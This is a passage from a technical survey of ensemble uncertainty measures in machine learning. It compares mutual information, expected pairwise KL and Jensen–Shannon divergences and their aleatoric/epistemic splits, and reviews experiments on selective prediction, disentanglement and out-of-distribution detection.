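The aleatoric part is unchanged. The new total, the expected pairwise cross-entropy, exceeds the entropy of the mean prediction by exactly the reverse mutual information. For D it is 0.168. As in the standard split, the parts add up exactly to the total, but this total can exceed ln K and isn't the entropy of any single prediction.

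Because EPKL has no limit, one very small probability can also dominate it. In D, the first member gives the second class a probability of one in a trillion. The divergence from the second member to the first is 0.455, compared with 0.020 the other way, and EPKL is 0.119. If that probability were one in a million, EPKL would fall to 0.050, and at one in 10¹⁸ it would rise to 0.188. Mutual information is 0.0070 in all three cases.

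Training does little to determine which of such values a network outputs. When the label is the first class, lowering the second class's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces the loss by only about a millionth. EPKL may therefore depend heavily on a part of the output that the data hardly constrain. An epistemic measure should arguably detect weakly constrained outputs, but the size of the score still depends on how far a network happened to push a negligible probability. If the computer rounds that probability to zero, EPKL becomes infinite. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single rare class can obscure the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in this way.

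Alamri and colleagues locate the problem by splitting reverse mutual information further. They compute g, the geometric mean of the members' predictions, by multiplying the M members' probabilities for each class, taking the M-th root and rescaling the results to sum to one. Reverse mutual information is the average divergence from g to the members plus a gap, KL(p̄‖g). The average divergence is finite if at least one class has nonzero probability under every member. The gap can still be infinite, because if one member gives a class zero probability and another does not, g is zero for that class while p̄ is positive.

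They regard the gap as a systematic effect and not as genuine disagreement. In B the two means coincide, so the gap is zero and the first part accounts for all 0.511. In D the gap makes up 0.102 of the 0.112. Denying that the gap is disagreement seems too strong, because it can't arise when all members agree. It is better described as sensitivity to disagreement about whether a class is possible at all.

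### A bounded version

The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the problem by comparing each of two predictions with their midpoint m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of p and q, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693). Averaging it over pairs of members gives the expected pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence (EPJS). Gillis and Trappenberg present EPJS as a compromise, more stable than EPKL but less sensitive. They also suggest that comparing pairs avoids the limits that come from mutual information's use of the mean prediction.

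The second advantage is doubtful. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of two members is exactly their mutual information as a two-member ensemble, so EPJS over distinct pairs is the average mutual information of all the pairs in the ensemble. For B and D, which have two members each, it equals the mutual information. For larger ensembles it cannot be higher. The midpoints of all the pairs average to p̄, and the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so

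EPJS over distinct pairs ≤ mutual information.

If five members are each certain of a different class, mutual information is 1.609 and EPJS is 0.693. EPJS may rank inputs differently, but it can't correct mutual information for being too low. Unlike EPKL, it also has no obvious formula that avoids computing every pair, because each pair's midpoint needs its own entropy.

### What should stand in for the true model?

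Another argument for EPKL, besides its sensitivity to rare classes, comes from how Schweighofer and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty. They define it as the extra surprise caused by a mismatch between the predicting model and the true model that generated the data, and measure it by the KL divergence from the first model's prediction to the second's. The true model is unknown, so a practical score needs a stand-in for it. Mutual information uses the mean prediction, but they object that the mean need not match any plausible true model.

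Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. Ensemble B describes the forecaster's beliefs. Its mean prediction is that of a fair coin, but the forecaster knows that the coin isn't fair. The average KL divergence from the members to the mean prediction is 0.368, while the average divergence between two members drawn independently, the EPKL, is 0.879.

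Schweighofer and colleagues also imagine a machine that lights up red or green when somebody presses a button. The user knows that it always shows the same colour but not which one, so a single press would remove all the uncertainty. The two possible predictions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give a mutual information of 0.693 and an infinite EPKL. They defend the infinite value by arguing that a user who had settled on green would be infinitely surprised by red. If the user instead considered every probability of green equally likely, mutual information would be 0.193 and EPKL 0.5. They also construct three sets of beliefs that have the same total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty under the standard split but different EPKL.

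The argument assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the posterior describes how likely each one is. It also relies on one interpretation of mutual information, which can also be understood as the average extra loss of a forecaster who predicts the mean because they don't know which member is right. Under this interpretation, the mean is the best forecast available but need not be true.

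If the forecaster instead uses one member picked at random, the average extra loss is EPKL. Reverse mutual information is the expected increase in loss from using a random member rather than the average. On this reading, mutual information suits a system that averages its networks, and EPKL suits one that uses a single network.

### Nine combinations

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, turned these choices into a framework. It asks which model predicts and what stands in for the truth, with three answers to each question. Every combination gives a total uncertainty, the cross-entropy from the prediction to the stand-in. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the prediction, averaged over members if a random member predicts. The epistemic part is the KL divergence:

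| Model that predicts | Truth: another network, b | Truth: mean prediction | Truth: each member in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen network, a | KL(pₐ‖p_b) | KL(pₐ‖p̄) | average of KL(pₐ‖pⱼ) |
| Mean prediction | KL(p̄‖p_b) | 0 | reverse mutual information |
| Random member | average of KL(pᵢ‖p_b) | mutual information | EPKL |

A single other network is usually a poor stand-in, but it makes sense when a small model's output has to match a larger one's. The zero in the middle is there because the mean prediction doesn't diverge from itself, so its entropy counts entirely as aleatoric uncertainty. If a random member predicts instead, the same entropy is the total uncertainty and splits into two parts. Alamri and colleagues similarly treat disagreement between networks as a separate epistemic term if a developer will deploy one of them, but as part of the entropy if the developer will deploy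 their average.

In the table, reverse mutual information is the measure for a system that predicts with the mean, but the forecaster in the previous section, who also predicted with the mean, had an extra loss equal to mutual information. The measures differ because the divergence is taken in opposite directions. Schweighofer and colleagues draw outcomes from the predicting model and score them under the stand-in for the truth, while ordinary prediction loss draws outcomes from the truth and scores them under the predicting model. They acknowledge that the opposite order gives the same set of measures with different interpretations, but they prefer theirs because it ties the aleatoric part to the model in use.

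Schweighofer and colleagues recount that Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) and Hofman and colleagues (2024) extended the framework beyond logarithmic loss by deriving families of uncertainty measures from other proper scoring rules, including squared error. The squared difference between two predictions is the same in both directions, so under squared error the counterparts of mutual information and reverse mutual information both equal the summed variance Σₖ Varₖ. The counterpart of EPKL is exactly twice that, so it always ranks inputs in the same order as the counterpart of mutual information. EPKL can rank inputs differently from mutual information only because KL divergence depends on direction.

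Alamri and colleagues criticise the practice of generating measures from every combination of arguments because it gives users no guidance on which measure to choose. In their approach, the user first chooses the loss and how to evaluate the model, and these choices determine a single epistemic term. For logarithmic loss averaged over outcomes drawn from the model, that term is mutual information.

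### Does EPKL pick out mistakes better?

Schweighofer and colleagues tested their measures on selective prediction, where a classifier answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image datasets. They then ranked the test images by each uncertainty score and measured accuracy on subsets ranging from the most certain half to all of the images. The figures below summarise accuracy over that range, in percent, averaged over the datasets. The last row uses the average cross-entropy from one chosen network to each member, a measure of total uncertainty designed for a system that predicts with that network.

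| Score | One network predicts | Average predicts | Random member predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 88.12 | 90.23 | 88.79 |
| Expected pairwise cross-entropy | 88.22 | 90.30 | 88.90 |
| Average member entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 | 88.63 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 | 88.75 |
| Reverse mutual information | 87.60 | 89.52 | 88.22 |
| EPKL | 87.85 | 89.78 | 88.48 |
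| Cross-entropy from the chosen network | 88.24 | 89.46 | 87.96 |

The expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) did worse than mutual information by nearly 0.3 points, whichever model made the predictions. The expected pairwise cross-entropy, which is EPKL plus the members' average entropy, did better than the entropy of the mean prediction by about 0.1 points, but standard deviations over five runs were also up to about 0.1.

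Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the score should match the model that predicts. Their results support this strongly only when the ensemble average predicts. In that case, the score built around one network did 0.84 points worse than the best ensemble score. When one network predicted, its own score did only 0.02 points better than the expected pairwise cross-entropy. In a related test, they used AUROC to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. For a single network, the best score was the average KL divergence from that network to each member. For the ensemble average and for a random member, the expected pairwise cross-entropy was best.

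Their earlier experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were more favourable to EPKL. Schweighofer and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining members. Three varied only the last layer of one network, using either 2,000 samples from a fast approximate version of HMC, 2,000 dropout samples or ten separate last layers. The fourth combined ten complete networks with different architectures. These are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones:

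| Members | Average member entropy | Mutual information | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, approximate HMC | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| Last layer, dropout | 0.866 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Ten last layers | 0.910 | 0.661 | 0.824 |
| Ten complete networks | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.795 |

EPKL beat mutual information for all three last-layer methods, by as much as 0.163, but lost to it for complete networks. The pattern was almost the same in selective prediction, with gains of 0.011 for dropout and 0.034 for ten last layers, a tie for approximate HMC and a loss of 0.003 for complete networks. Together with the later results, this suggests that EPKL helps most when the members are variations on one network, and adds little or does harm when they come from separate training runs. Two studies by overlapping teams aren't enough to establish this as a rule. For every method except approximate HMC, the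 average member entropy also beat both measures of disagreement, which fits the earlier point that the source of the uncertainty hardly matters when the aim is to catch mistakes.

Choosing examples for people to label is a more direct test of an epistemic measure, because labels should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits from MNIST and repeatedly added the five images that scored highest under a given measure, retraining five networks each time. Mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures, and EPKL and reverse mutual information were the worst of all the scores they tried. But choosing at random worked better than any of these scores until the training set reached about 100 images.

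## Do the two parts measure what their names say?

The algebra in the last two sections is exact, but it doesn't show that average member entropy measures noise in the data or that mutual information measures missing knowledge. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that good measures should have and checked whether the standard measures have them.

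They describe a classifier's state of knowledge about an input as a belief, meaning a distribution over the possible predictions. The members of an ensemble are a sample from it. An epistemic measure should then have these properties:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the belief settles on a single prediction.
- It is largest when every possible prediction is equally likely, which they take to represent complete ignorance.
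- It rises, or at least doesn't fall, when the belief spreads out around the same mean.
- It stays the same when the belief moves to a different mean and keeps its spread.

Mutual information is never negative and is zero for a settled belief, but it isn't largest under ignorance and it changes when the belief shifts. A coin of unknown bias shows both failures. Each row below is a different belief about the bias, which is the coin's probability of heads.

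| Belief about the bias | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information | EPKL | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | infinite | 0.500 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.027 |

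In the first row, the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, yet mutual information is only 0.193 and the standard split attributes most of the uncertainty to noise. In the second row, the forecaster knows that the coin always lands the same way up, but not which way. Mutual information is at its maximum there, even though the forecaster knows a good deal about the coin. EPKL, given for both beliefs in the previous section, has the same fault.

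The last two beliefs are equally wide, but mutual information is slightly higher for the one further from even odds. (Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043.) Variance is the same for both. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer the variance split partly because they believe it avoids the failures of mutual information. Variance does avoid this failure, but it is still three times as high for the one-sided coin as for complete ignorance.

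All three measures fail the ignorance test for the same reason. Suppose each possible bias b in the uniform belief is replaced with a one-sided coin, which has probability b of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The mean is unchanged, but the belief now sits entirely at 0 and 1, which is as spread out as it can be. Any measure that strictly rises with spread must therefore score the one-sided coin above the unknown one, so the list's requirements on spread and ignorance can't both hold in their strict forms.

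Mutual information can't fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. The spread leaves the total entropy unchanged and can only lower the average entropy, because entropy is concave. Wimmer and colleagues also report that mutual information can fall in this case, and Grünefeld and colleagues and Toure and Stephens repeat the claim. But Wimmer and colleagues' example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the property.

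Toure and Stephens defend the dependence on location because a measure that ignored location would handle rare classes as poorly as variance does. That seems a good reason for anyone who cares about those classes to drop the requirement that a measure ignore location.

### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. How much this matters depends on the task. Mutual information works as intended for choosing which examples to label, the task Houlsby and colleagues designed it for. The one-sided coin is the better choice there because a single toss reveals everything about it, whereas a single head from the unknown coin only moves the forecaster's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

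The difference is more serious for detection. When one network classifies the ankle boot as a 1 with high confidence and another classifies it as a 7 with high confidence, their disagreement is a good sign of ignorance. But if every network gives all ten digits equal probability, their predictions agree, so mutual information is zero and the split assigns the full 2.303 nats to noise, even though no network can identify the boot. A detector based on disagreement therefore misses ignorance that all the networks share.

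### Several quantities under two names

The aleatoric part has a related problem. Average member entropy estimates the noise in the data from the classifier's current beliefs. For the unknown coin it is 0.5, but the real coin's entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

They also doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting the epistemic part from the total leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise, and that this bound should rise towards the true noise as data accumulate.

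*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using each term for several different quantities. They have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the average member entropy, and the predictive entropy that would remain after unlimited training data. These can all differ, since a model may be unable to represent the process it learns from, and the evaluation data may come from a different source. They have used "epistemic uncertainty" for the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, and the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited training data would bring. Parameter entropy is a poor indicator of the other two because many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

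Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that mutual information only estimates this long-run fall in entropy, and can be far off. After unlimited tosses of the unknown coin, the entropy of the prediction stays at 0.693 if the coin is fair, but falls by 0.693, to zero, if it always lands heads. The mutual information of 0.193 is the average fall over everything the forecaster considers possible, and it is wrong for most actual coins. A neural network adds a further error, because the probabilities it uses may not resemble a careful forecaster's beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues think it is often better to read mutual information as roughly how much one would learn about the parameters from the next label. They would replace the two-way division by specifying a decision and a loss, then deriving a measure of uncertainty from them.

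### When several answers are right

Another test of an epistemic measure is whether it predicts how wrong the classifier is. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to language models answering questions. It groups answers that mean the same thing, so each question becomes a classification problem. It defines true epistemic uncertainty as KL(p*‖p), where p* is the correct distribution over answers and p is the model's.

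If only one answer is right, this divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, and high mutual information is then a useful warning. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, so when it is high, the mean prediction must be too spread out to give the right answer a high probability. With two classes, for example, mutual information of 0.5 or more means that neither class has a probability above about 0.8, so the divergence is at least 0.22. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a low divergence, since all the members may be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues show that such errors must be uncommon if the model's average loss is low.

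The argument fails when several answers are right. One question in the collection asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the correct distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. If three models are each certain of a different one of these answers, their mutual information is 1.099, the maximum for three models. But their mean prediction gives each answer a probability of one third, and its divergence from the correct distribution is only 0.004.

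A single prediction doesn't help either, because a model that knows the correct distribution and one that doesn't can produce the same prediction p. The error is zero if the correct distribution equals p, but it is at least ln K if the only right answer is the one to which p gives the lowest probability, since with K answers that probability is at most 1/K.

Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions and estimated the correct distributions from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. Existing uncertainty methods did little better than chance on these questions, though co-occurrence counts give only a rough estimate of the correct distributions. The result also depends on what mutual information is meant to measure. In the fire-triangle case, each of the three models is badly wrong and only their average is right. The high mutual information is a false alarm if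 it is meant to show whether the average is reliable, but it may not be if it is meant to show whether any of the models understands the question.

### Do the two parts rise and fall together?

If the two parts measure different things, an image's rank on one shouldn't determine its rank on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both parts of the entropy split for twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. It compared the parts by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

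Some correlation between the two parts is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are comparatively rare in ImageNet and networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 by comparing disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic uncertainty. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score from an ordinary network's softmax output and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The two kinds of score therefore don't have to agree on these data, and when they do, Mucsányi and colleagues attribute it to the formulas.

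de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If noise and ignorance really do occur together in a dataset, then accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. The objection is sound, but it can't by itself explain correlations of 0.78 and above if the unavoidable part is only 0.45. That figure may be too low, though, because it relies on an imperfect epistemic estimate, and errors in an estimate usually weaken a correlation.

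How closely the measures agree also depends on the type of image. Schweighofer and colleagues used ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 to rank images by each measure in their framework. On CIFAR-10 test images, mutual information, reverse mutual information and EPKL gave similar rankings, and so did most of the total and aleatoric measures among themselves. On LSUN, scene photographs that the networks had never seen, correlations were very low overall, although those three epistemic measures remained among the most alike. The close agreement on familiar images was within each kind of measure, so it is little evidence about whether the two kinds are separate. The results do suggest that the choice between mutual information and EPKL hardly matters for familiar images and matters more for unfamiliar ones, which fits the algebra of the previous section.

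### Changing one cause at a time

An experiment can avoid the problem of correlated causes by changing one cause and holding the other fixed. De Jong and colleagues require each estimate to be consistent, meaning that it changes with its own cause, and orthogonal, meaning that it doesn't change with the other. Most earlier evaluations checked only consistency, which isn't enough, because total uncertainty would pass that check if it were reported as both estimates.

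They ran two experiments. In one, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the loss of accuracy in each experiment stands in for them. Write uₐ and uₑ for the estimates, Uₐ and Uₑ for the true values, and ρ for correlation. Their disentanglement error is

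¼ ( |ρ(uₐ, Uₐ) − 1| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₑ) − 1| + |ρ(uₐ, Uₑ)| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₐ)| ),

which is zero for perfect separation.

Across four datasets and four ways of producing members, the entropy split was largely consistent but not orthogonal. The main fault was that the aleatoric part changed with the amount of training data when it should have stayed constant. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that it rose with more data, but Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall in three out of four cases in a similar experiment. Pretraining can reverse the direction. When de Jong and colleagues started three networks from the same ImageNet weights and trained them further on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric part fell with more data. The epistemic part was also very small, probably because members that start from one solution tend to stay near it. Each part had a correlation above 0.9 with the other's cause.

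Mutual information did best in a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, where its correlation was only 0.015 with the accuracy lost to label noise and within 0.026 of 1 with the accuracy lost to missing data. Pairwise KL divergence correlated equally well with the loss from missing data, but it also had a correlation of 0.687 with the loss from label noise. A variance-based score gave similar results, with a label-noise correlation of 0.635. The aleatoric estimates failed in all three cases because their correlations with the loss from missing data were about 0.95. The overall errors were 0.248 for the entropy split, 0.407 for the variance-based version and 0.419 for the pairwise KL version.

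So in at least one large-scale setting, mutual information does measure epistemic uncertainty, but average member entropy doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty. The test has limits, which de Jong and colleagues partly acknowledge. It uses averages over whole test sets, so it can't show that the split is right for any particular image. It also relies on correlation, which ignores the size of a change, so a tiny but steady change would pass as easily as a large one.

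Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images in test collections to about three pixels by three, and accuracy collapsed. Aleatoric uncertainty rose, but in most cases epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and very low. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, nearly all of the added uncertainty was epistemic, while with a deep ensemble both parts rose. Total uncertainty was also about five times as high with the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble. Which part rises for a strange input therefore depends on how the members were produced as well as on the input.

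### Pairs of values that cannot occur

The value of one part also limits the values the other can take. With two members and two classes, aleatoric uncertainty is zero only if each member is certain of a class. Mutual information is then 0 if the members agree and 0.693 if they don't. With five members that are all certain, it can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673, because the mean probability of each class has to be a multiple of one fifth.

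Christensen and colleagues mapped the pairs that a finite ensemble can't reach but an unlimited one could. Between the isolated points, the lowest aleatoric uncertainty for a given total comes from an ensemble in which one member is undecided between two classes and all the others are certain. Suppose M − 1 members give the first class a probability of 1, and the last member gives the second class a probability of s. Write h(s) for the entropy of the prediction (1 − s, s). Then

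aleatoric = h(s)/M, total = h(s/M), mutual information = h(s/M) − h(s)/M.

Since h(s) is never more than ln 2, aleatoric uncertainty along this boundary is at most ln(2)/M. The excluded region lies within that limit, which is 0.347 for two members, 0.139 for five and 0.069 for ten.

On the boundary near zero, where s is small, mutual information is about (s/M) ln M and aleatoric uncertainty is about (s/M)(1 + ln(1/s)). Aleatoric uncertainty shrinks more slowly as s falls, so it must exceed epistemic uncertainty once the total is low enough. With two classes, this happens below a total of about 0.64 for two members, 0.26 for five and 0.10 for ten. Ensemble D from the earlier sections is almost on the boundary. A rule that flags an input when more than half of its uncertainty is epistemic could never flag an input like D, whichever two member predictions produced its mean.

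Christensen and colleagues prove that these curves bound the region when there are two classes. If two members are undecided, moving their predictions slightly apart by equal amounts leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the average entropy, so an ensemble with the lowest possible aleatoric uncertainty has at most one undecided member. For three or more classes, the bound is a conjecture supported by their simulations. Predictions from their trained networks also stayed outside the excluded region.

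### Epistemic collapse

Christensen and colleagues use the boundary to help explain epistemic collapse, in which measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as networks grow, even when data remain limited. They trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three classes from each dataset as unfamiliar inputs. Both parts fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest. Accuracy and detection of the held-out classes both improved, so lower epistemic values did not mean a worse ranking of inputs. The aleatoric part often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic part did, although their names suggest that the epistemic part should do better.

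Adding ensemble members instead raised the epistemic share, and detection improved with both parts. Some of that rise could still be an artefact of ensemble size, because the jackknife only partly corrects for this when there are few members.

Their explanation is that larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall near zero, where aleatoric uncertainty has to be the larger part. More members shrink the excluded region and loosen the constraint. As they acknowledge, this can only be a partial explanation. The boundary sets a maximum for mutual information, but it doesn't explain why large networks would agree with each other more than that maximum requires.

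Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses in Bayesian networks even with little training data, when it ought to be high. To explain this collapse, Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones and averages away their differences before producing an output. Experiments with wider networks and with ensembles of ensembles were consistent with this idea.

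The earlier case shows how such averaging would work. Half of all networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9), which gives a mutual information of 0.368. If these are small networks, and each large network averages two of them picked at random, then a quarter of the large networks predict (0.9, 0.1), a quarter (0.1, 0.9) and half (0.5, 0.5). The total is still 0.693, but mutual information halves to 0.184 and aleatoric uncertainty rises from 0.325 to 0.509. Half of what was measured as ignorance is now measured as noise, although the data are the same. Averaging of this kind can't be the whole cause either, because it doesn't change the total, and in the experiments of Christensen and colleagues both parts fell.

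## Do these measures detect inputs unlike the training data?

In theory, epistemic measures should be the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because ensemble members should agree on inputs like the training digits and disagree on the ankle boot. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) state this assumption in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* and observe that much of the literature takes it for granted. Detecting inputs from an unseen source has become a standard test of epistemic measures, according to *probly* (2026), a paper describing a software library of uncertainty methods.

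### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Schweighofer and colleagues ran this test with ensembles of ten networks. They trained separate ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They tested each ensemble on unfamiliar images from the other three datasets and from LSUN (photographs of scenes), which gives 16 pairs of training and unfamiliar datasets.

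Two measures of total uncertainty, the entropy of the mean prediction and the expected pairwise cross-entropy, had the highest average AUROC. An epistemic measure did best on only one pair of datasets, with Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Results were similar with two other network architectures, except that the best measure was the average member entropy, which is supposed to measure noise.

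Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that these datasets may contain little noise, but they didn't test this explanation. A simplified case shows why noise would matter. Suppose there are two classes, and all members are certain of the same class on every clear image. A fraction a of the familiar images are ambiguous, and on these every member gives even odds, as in ensemble A. The rest are clear. The members disagree on a fraction d of the unfamiliar images, as in ensemble B, and all give even odds on the rest. If ties count as half a win, then

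AUROC of total uncertainty = 1 − a/2,

AUROC of mutual information = (1 + d)/2.

Every unfamiliar image has a total uncertainty of 0.693, which is higher than that of a clear image and equal to that of an ambiguous one. Mutual information is above zero only where the members disagree. Total uncertainty is therefore the better detector when a < 1 − d, meaning that the fraction of familiar images that are ambiguous is smaller than the fraction of unfamiliar images on which the members share the same uncertainty. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.6, total uncertainty scores 0.95 and mutual information scores 0.80. If a rises to 0.6, the score for total uncertainty falls to 0.70 and the score for mutual information stays the same. Mutual information has the advantage of not flagging smudged digits, but this matters little on a benchmark that has few of them.

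Some other results favour mutual information. Toure and Stephens trained an ensemble of five networks on the hospital records of adults in intensive care and used newborns as the unfamiliar cases. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the highest class probability. Hospital records are probably noisier than curated photographs, which would fit the explanation, but the result comes from only one ensemble.

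*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information more useful than the highest class probability, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Schweighofer and colleagues had found no advantage for epistemic measures on that pair. The later work used large pretrained models, which may explain the difference. Its evidence includes mutual information that was on average 3.4 times as high for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee that a measure reliably ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. In the hospital test, variance had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.750).

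### Corrupted images and other ways of producing members

A photograph from another dataset usually differs a great deal from the training data. To study smaller changes, Schweighofer and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. They averaged their results over 15 kinds of corruption. Epistemic measures detected the corrupted images better than total and aleatoric measures did at intermediate severities, and equally well at the highest.

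It isn't clear why the lead disappears. Severe corruption may remove so much detail that the image becomes ambiguous. The members would then all become uncertain, and the aleatoric part would rise as well. This would fit what Wimmer and colleagues found for images shrunk to a few pixels.

The results also depended on how the members were produced:

| Members | 16 dataset pairs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
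|---|---|---|
| Ten separate networks | Total measures best | Epistemic measures ahead at intermediate severity, level at the highest |
| Dropout samples | Total measures best, epistemic measures generally poor | Best measures of each kind about level, except at the highest severity |
| Laplace samples, last layer only | Total and aleatoric measures nearly identical, and much better than epistemic ones | Total and aleatoric measures ahead at every severity |

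Schweighofer and colleagues think the Laplace samples probably don't disagree much with the original network on unfamiliar images, which would leave little disagreement for mutual information to measure. This is plausible because the samples all come from the neighbourhood of one solution. The samples were also often inaccurate, so some of the weakness may come from the particular version of the Laplace method they used.

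### Photographs selected because they fool a classifier

Epistemic measures did much better in the 2023 experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues, which used networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that belong to none of the ImageNet classes but that an ordinary network had confidently assigned to one of them. A second test used ImageNet-A, whose photographs do belong to ImageNet classes but had fooled an ordinary network into a wrong answer. These are the AUROCs for telling each collection from ordinary ImageNet images, using the same four ways of producing members as in their test on mistakes:

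| Test images | Members | Entropy of the mean prediction | Average member entropy | Mutual information | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Last layer, approximate HMC | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet-O | Last layer, dropout | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-O | Ten last layers | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| ImageNet-O | Ten complete networks | 0.703 | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
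| ImageNet-A | Last layer, approximate HMC | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet-A | Last layer, dropout | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-A | Ten last layers | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-A | Ten complete networks | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

EPKL beat mutual information whenever the ensemble members shared everything but their last layer. The gain was largest, at 0.119, for ten last layers on ImageNet-A. With ten complete networks, the two measures were about equal on ImageNet-O, where the difference of 0.001 was far smaller than the reported variation of 0.008, and EPKL was worse by 0.010 on ImageNet-A. The same pattern appeared when the task was to detect mistakes, so the results again support EPKL mainly for ensembles that save compute by sharing layers.

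On ImageNet-O, the epistemic measures mostly beat the entropy of the mean prediction, which seems to contradict the 16-pair benchmark. The way the images were selected probably explains much of this. ImageNet-O includes only photographs that a network classified confidently, which excludes many that high entropy would have caught and makes disagreement between ensemble members relatively more useful. It is a fair test of how well a detector handles deceptive images, but a poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar images in general.

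The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, and no attacker searched for a perturbation that would mislead the networks under test. Schweighofer and colleagues present the dataset as a test of detecting adversarial examples because its creators call the photographs "natural adversarial examples". The AUROC of 0.890 shows that mutual information is good at recognising difficult photographs, but it is hardly evidence that mutual information would detect an attack.

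### Does an uncertain prediction mean an unfamiliar input?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to any use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect inputs unlike the training data. That uncertainty is about which of the training classes fits an input, not whether the input came from a different source. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it happens to have the features that separate the two. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from both.

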